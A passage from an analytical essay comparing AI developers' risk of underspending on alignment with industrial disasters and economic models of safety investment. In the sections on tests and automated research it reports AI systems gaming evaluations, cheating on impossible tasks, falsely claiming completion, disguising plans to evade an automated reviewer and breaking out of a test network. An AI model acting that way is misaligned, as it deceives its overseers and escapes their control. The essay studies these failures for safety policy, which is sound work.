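| False assurance from success | Shuttle seals eroded on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve | Each model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes stricter tests harder to justify |
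| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators dealt with routine faults informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

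In the terms used for BP and Boeing, this is a form of *misjudged risk*. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly accepts a danger because it is profitable. Challenger's managers were competent and believed the launch was safe. If AI developers are drifting in the same way, higher penalties for accidents may have little effect, because people who don't expect an accident don't expect to be penalized for one.

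Some of the four comparisons are better supported than others. Anthropic's own draft prospectus is evidence of production pressure, since it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. For structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on researchers who left frontier developers and complained in public. People who resign in protest are likely to have seen the worst cases, but they may also know things that outsiders cannot find out.

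False assurance was probably a greater danger before July 2026, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can point to a clean record any longer. It could return if they go a year without break-ins and conclude that the new barriers have solved the problem.

OpenAI's outside assessors should reduce the oversight problem, but they do not meet the standard that Barkett and colleagues propose. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, do not depend on its money, and can publish their own findings. They also want developers to release a model only after finding positive evidence that it is safe, and to let someone outside the normal chain of management stop a release. OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that they can stop a release themselves, but not that anyone could have overruled them if they had wanted to release it.

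Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and accept that such cases cannot show how often organisations with the same problems have disasters. Engineers could inspect an eroded seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. AI developers are also more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, and have set up substantial safety teams. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but admit that this is hard to verify.

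They also concede that the same facts fit organisations that are learning. A researcher may resign because a company is neglecting safety or because it has reasonably rejected their advice. A revised safety policy may be a retreat or a correction to a rule that did not work.

They suggest distinguishing learning from drift by tracking what prompts each change to a developer's policies. They expect a company that is learning to revise its rules when it receives new information about safety, and to keep or strengthen the thresholds at which extra precautions apply. They expect a drifting company to make its rules more permissive in response to competitors' moves.

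By this test, Anthropic's policy change in February looks like drift, since it loosened a promise and made what remained depend partly on the company's lead over its competitors. The pauses from August onwards look more like learning, because they followed break-ins and test results, and slowed the companies down while some rivals kept going. These are too few decisions to settle the matter, and most of them came within three months of a very public failure. A more informative case would be how OpenAI treats its new monitoring when a rival next releases a better model. Relaxing it without new evidence about safety would support Barkett and colleagues' account.

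## Where the comparison with alignment research breaks down

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly added containment and security. A refinery's process-safety staff would find this work familiar, because it uses known engineering methods to contain something hazardous. Research on unsolved alignment problems is different because a developer can't buy a solution, however much it is willing to spend. For example, nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a highly capable model is honest or has only learned what honest answers look like to its examiners.

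### Containment resembles process safety

Suppose a developer tests its agents on an isolated network with one barrier between them and the internet. A second barrier would cost $2m a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500m break-in from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected losses by $5m a year, so the barrier is worth buying. The developer can work this out as a refinery would for a flare. If managers rejected the second barrier and a break-in followed, investigators could test the four explanations much as they can for BP.

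The cybersecurity cases are a closer match than the refinery, because an agent that searches for a way out behaves more like a hacker than a corroding pipe. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should bear similar responsibility for misuse of their systems. A developer that expected to pay for crimes committed with a stolen model would have more reason to guard it.

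Some alignment work falls between containment and unsolved problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates *crisp* tasks, where success is easy to verify, from *fuzzy* ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is any good. Training a model to resist a known set of tricks is fairly crisp. Deciding whether a year of experiments shows that the next model will be safe is fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in such judgments. The fuzzier the work, the less we can learn from the industrial cases about whether a firm is doing enough of it.

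### No agreed remedy or price

In 1932 a US court held that a tugboat's operators had been careless because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one. Investigators could make much the same comparison for the flare at Texas City or the second sensor on the 737 MAX, but not for alignment research, because no amount of research is known to be enough.

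Economists can still estimate how much a solution would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (more than $310bn for the United States) is justified, even with no weight on future generations. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

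The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If 340 million Americans each value a one-percentage-point reduction at $100,000, the total is $34tn. Spending $310bn a year for 20 years costs $6.2tn, ignoring discounting, so it is worth the cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.18 percentage points. The research might not achieve even that seemingly small reduction. If only a few hundred people had useful ideas, the first few billion dollars could employ them all and the rest could achieve almost nothing.

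An alignment researcher asking for another $10m often cannot say what it will achieve or how anyone will know if it worked, so the request is easy to refuse. The industrial remedies may also have been less clear beforehand than they look in hindsight, and drug companies fund research without knowing whether it will succeed. But a drug company can tell from a clinical trial whether a drug works, and it has something to sell if it does. The uncertainty about alignment research makes underspending more likely than it was at BP. It also makes underspending harder to prove, because a developer can truthfully say that nobody has shown what the extra money would achieve.

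### Safety that customers will pay for

Alignment research can make an AI model sell better, whereas a safety flare at a refinery does nothing for petrol sales. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it partly to give machines goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then used the method to make ChatGPT.

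*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far this commercial incentive goes. In its scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on it. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost, not the provider. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because agencies will pay more for a safer one.

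The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, the agencies decide how much training to add, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of data in the provider's safety training, with n = 1 for the untrained model, and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data help less with the agency's specific task. b measures the loss from mistakes, β measures how quickly more data reduce mistakes, and a covers everything else. The formula has the same form as one Gordon and Loeb use for security breaches.

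Each agency adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. Agencies usually add more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes business from the others. The provider may do too little training, because its fees capture only part of what the training saves the agencies.

Suppose there are ten agencies, and each wants its total, k + n^ρ, to be 8, where ρ is one-half. Suppose also that the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and that a unit of data costs anyone $1m. Tsoy's formulas then give the following results.

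| | The provider's own choice | Best for the industry's total profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data the provider adds | 5.25 units | 24 units |
| Data each agency adds | 5.5 units | 3 units |
| Total cost | $60.25m | $54m |
| Safety level of each chatbot | 8 | 8 |

The provider does less than a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. Travellers still get chatbots that are just as safe, because the agencies make up the difference, at an extra cost of $6.25m.

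Travel agencies can repair some of a model's faults because they have records of real bookings to train on, but they could not repair a model that had learned to deceive the people overseeing it. For faults like that, customers would have only the fixes the provider had paid for, and the provider's underinvestment would make the product less safe.

Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer as a developer adds training data. It leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. Within those limits, it suggests that AI developers are less likely than refineries to neglect prevention, at least for faults that customers notice. The same incentive seems to have led profit-seeking owners to keep nuclear reactors running reliably.

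An AI developer could reduce customer complaints every year without learning anything about rare, severe failures. BP's managers were similarly falsely reassured by a falling injury rate, which didn't measure the risk of a major accident.

### Research that rivals can use

A published alignment method can help every developer, whereas repairing a pump at one refinery doesn't improve the pumps at others. Suppose a project costs $10m and publishing the result averts $4m of expected losses at each of five developers. The project is worth $20m to them together but only $4m to whichever one pays for it, so each would rather wait for another to do it.

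Some developers share their work anyway. Anthropic has released the code for a system that automates some alignment research, so others can use it on their own models. A company may do this to attract researchers or improve its reputation. It may also gain from its rivals' safety, since a disaster at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them. In the example, if the improvement at each of the four rivals also saves the funder $1.5m, the project is worth $10m to the funder and just breaks even.

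Sharing safety knowledge can be risky. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of US cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers may likewise hold back safety findings that would reveal how their models work.

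Safety work in other industries can also benefit competitors. An airline that screens its bags also protects other airlines, and oil companies share safety standards. Alignment research is probably easier to copy than bag screening or safety standards, so underspending is more likely, though how much more likely is uncertain. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show how rivals would respond to one another's research.

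### Fewer warnings, and tests that a model may recognise

Airlines and oil companies have decades of accident records, and their engineers can often recognize the precursors of an accident. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but a developer cannot safely test this by giving the model that chance. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings.

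A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations. In 1,000 realistic tests, it should fail about ten. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, it should fail only about one, and the developer would see the same result from a model that was ten times safer.

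Many tests may not help if they share a flaw. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five clear it is about one in 3,000. Now suppose all five rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that they will all clear the model if the assumption is wrong. Each study's overall chance of error can still be 20%, but the chance that all five are wrong is now about one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when copies of the same AI model do the research, because the copies are likely to share blind spots.

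AI developers have one large advantage over airlines. The GAO could not compare airlines' safety because crashes were too rare, whereas a developer can test the same model in thousands of simulated situations before releasing it. Many kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure this way. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from early 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

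Publishing a test can make it less informative, since developers then have a reason to train for it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated what happens when test designers keep a test's contents private. The gap between a model's scores and its users' satisfaction shrank on most tests but widened on a few. In real companies, reports of actual failures would be a useful check on test scores. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system modelled on the one US aviation uses for near misses.

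AI developers may have better information about common faults than an airline or a refinery does, and less excuse for neglecting them. But they have much worse information about rare or concealed faults, which makes both *unseen benefit* and *misjudged risk* more likely.

### Losses too large to pay for or learn from

BP survived a $65bn loss, but the damage from the worst outcomes people fear from AI would exceed any company's assets, which makes the judgment-proof problem extreme. On Jones's figures, Americans would value removing a 1% risk of death for everyone in the country at $34tn. A developer worth $1tn that expected to lose everything in such a disaster would value the same reduction at $10bn, or about 0.03% as much.

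Nuclear power is a partial precedent for limiting AI developers' liability. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the US nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance it could obtain. The cap helps victims get some money quickly but doesn't limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap if they submit to certification of their safety practices. Certification could lead developers to spend more on prevention, but the cap would reduce what they stood to lose in a disaster, so the effect on spending would depend on how demanding the certifiers were.

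A developer's executives and researchers, along with their families, would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. If they believed the risk was high, they would have a strong personal reason to reduce it, whatever their company could afford to pay. But competition can weaken this reason, because an executive who expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway may see little to gain from holding back. A personal stake also does not help people who misread the danger, as the crew at Macondo seem to have done.

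AI developers may also be unable to learn from disaster as the oil industry and Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be both unrecoverable and too unclear for anyone to learn from. Smaller failures may come first, as in July 2026, when agents broke out of a test network. But engineers learn mainly about test networks from such incidents, and may learn little about a more capable model that waits to act until nobody can stop it.

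This difference makes underspending more likely, and the reasoning needs few assumptions beyond the size of the possible loss. How much the difference matters depends on the chance of such a loss, which experts dispute.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Alignment research may help developers build more capable models or lead them to release models sooner, whereas a second sensor on the 737 MAX would not have helped Boeing build a faster aircraft. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems.

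Alignment research can increase the total risk if it leads developers to release more models. For example, a developer plans to release two models, each with a 4% chance of causing a disaster. Research then halves the risk of each model, and the developer is so reassured that it releases five over the same period. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 7.8% to 9.6%. Training with human feedback may have had some of this effect, since it turned language models into products that attracted a lot of money to AI development.

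Whether this is a reason to spend less depends on what would have happened otherwise. If rivals were going to release five models anyway, making each one safer is an improvement. The effect also depends on the type of research. Better ways to make models follow instructions are immediately useful in a product, but research on detecting when a model is lying may mainly give the developer reasons to delay a release.

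Companies are more willing to pay for alignment research that also helps them develop products. But a developer could spend a large and growing safety budget on such work and still spend too little on preventing disasters. The evidence that safety research raises overall risk is weak, since it consists mostly of models and arguments about what might have happened without that research.

### Automated alignment research

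Alignment research has depended on a small number of skilled people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers". They built AI agents that did better than people on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether such agents could help alignment keep pace with models that already help build their successors.

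*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests when tricked. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

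The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also worked on a test hidden from them, and the methods chosen for more testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. Six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. One person working for the full eight hours allowed would cost $1,200.

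Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The 28 human participants could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. The hidden test guards against this inflation. The agents' speed is harder to dismiss, since they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

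In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, and using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The similar scores therefore do not mean that the two versions were almost equally safe.

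Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In a few, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

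If research becomes cheaper, a developer may be right to spend less on it. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the firm spent $1.23m and cut its chance of a breach from 60% to 17%. If each dollar became ten times as effective, the firm would do best to spend only about $500,000, which would cut the chance of a breach to 5.5%. So a falling alignment budget would not by itself show neglect, and comparing budgets over time would be even less informative than it is now.

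Lower costs make underspending less likely for faults that people can already measure, but may do little for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' arguments may eventually become too complex for people to check. A developer could then have plenty of cheap research and be wrongly confident in it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to problems that are hard to judge. Managers may also fund work on measurable faults because agents make visible progress on them, and leave the unsolved problems to the few people still working by hand.

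### The dispute over industrial comparisons

Sceptics on AI safety forums doubt that aviation's methods will transfer. A checklist works in a cockpit because people understand flying well enough to know what belongs on it, and nobody understands AI research that well. If a developer copied expensive procedures that did not fit its work, staff might follow them mechanically and then get used to ignoring them, which is the normalization of deviance that the procedures were supposed to prevent. The sceptics would still keep a few of aviation's habits, such as reporting mistakes without blame and encouraging junior crew to challenge the captain.

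Kierans and colleagues defend using other industries' methods selectively. They cite research in which hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices uncovered dangers in machine-learning systems, though the tools remained workable only with continuous monitoring after release. They accept that some methods fit only part of the problem. The usual practice of reporting and patching software flaws suits a specific product such as a medical AI system, but they argue that a general model with a dangerous ability cannot be patched without full retraining.

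Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that this last claim is too strong for some faults, since half an hour of training reduced them in small models. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still have the ability to help with them, and someone may find a new way around the refusal.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that experts disagree about AI's risks. Hatz replies that comparing unlike technologies can still be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

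That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not support a prediction that AI developers will underspend as BP did. That prediction is justified only if the same causes are present. They largely are in containment, where a manager can save money today by omitting a known safeguard against a danger that may not appear for years. The sceptics have the better case on unsolved research, where nobody could list the safeguards needed. Even there, some findings about managers should hold. People who earn bonuses for launching products will probably neglect inspections or experiments that earn them nothing.

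The table compares underspending on alignment research with underspending in the industrial cases.

| Difference from the industrial cases | Effect on underspending | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreed remedy or price | More likely, and harder to prove | Moderate: the uncertainty is plain, but its effect on budgets is unmeasured |
| Alignment work can improve products | Less likely for faults customers notice; little help with rare, severe ones | Moderate for ordinary errors: one historical example and Tsoy's model; none for catastrophes |
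| Rivals can use published research | More likely, unless developers gain enough from one another's safety | Weak: sound economic reasoning, but little data on AI developers |
| Few accident records, and models may recognise tests | More likely for rare or hidden faults; perhaps less likely for common ones | Moderate: common faults are measurable, but hidden ones are hard to study |
| Losses could exceed any firm's assets and prevent learning | More likely | Strong in theory, but untested, and the chance of such a loss is disputed |
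| Some safety research may speed up AI | Unclear: firms pay more readily, but the money may avert less harm | Weak: theoretical models and disputed history |
| AI agents may make research cheaper | Less likely for measurable faults; unclear for unsolved problems | Moderate for known faults in small models; weak beyond them |
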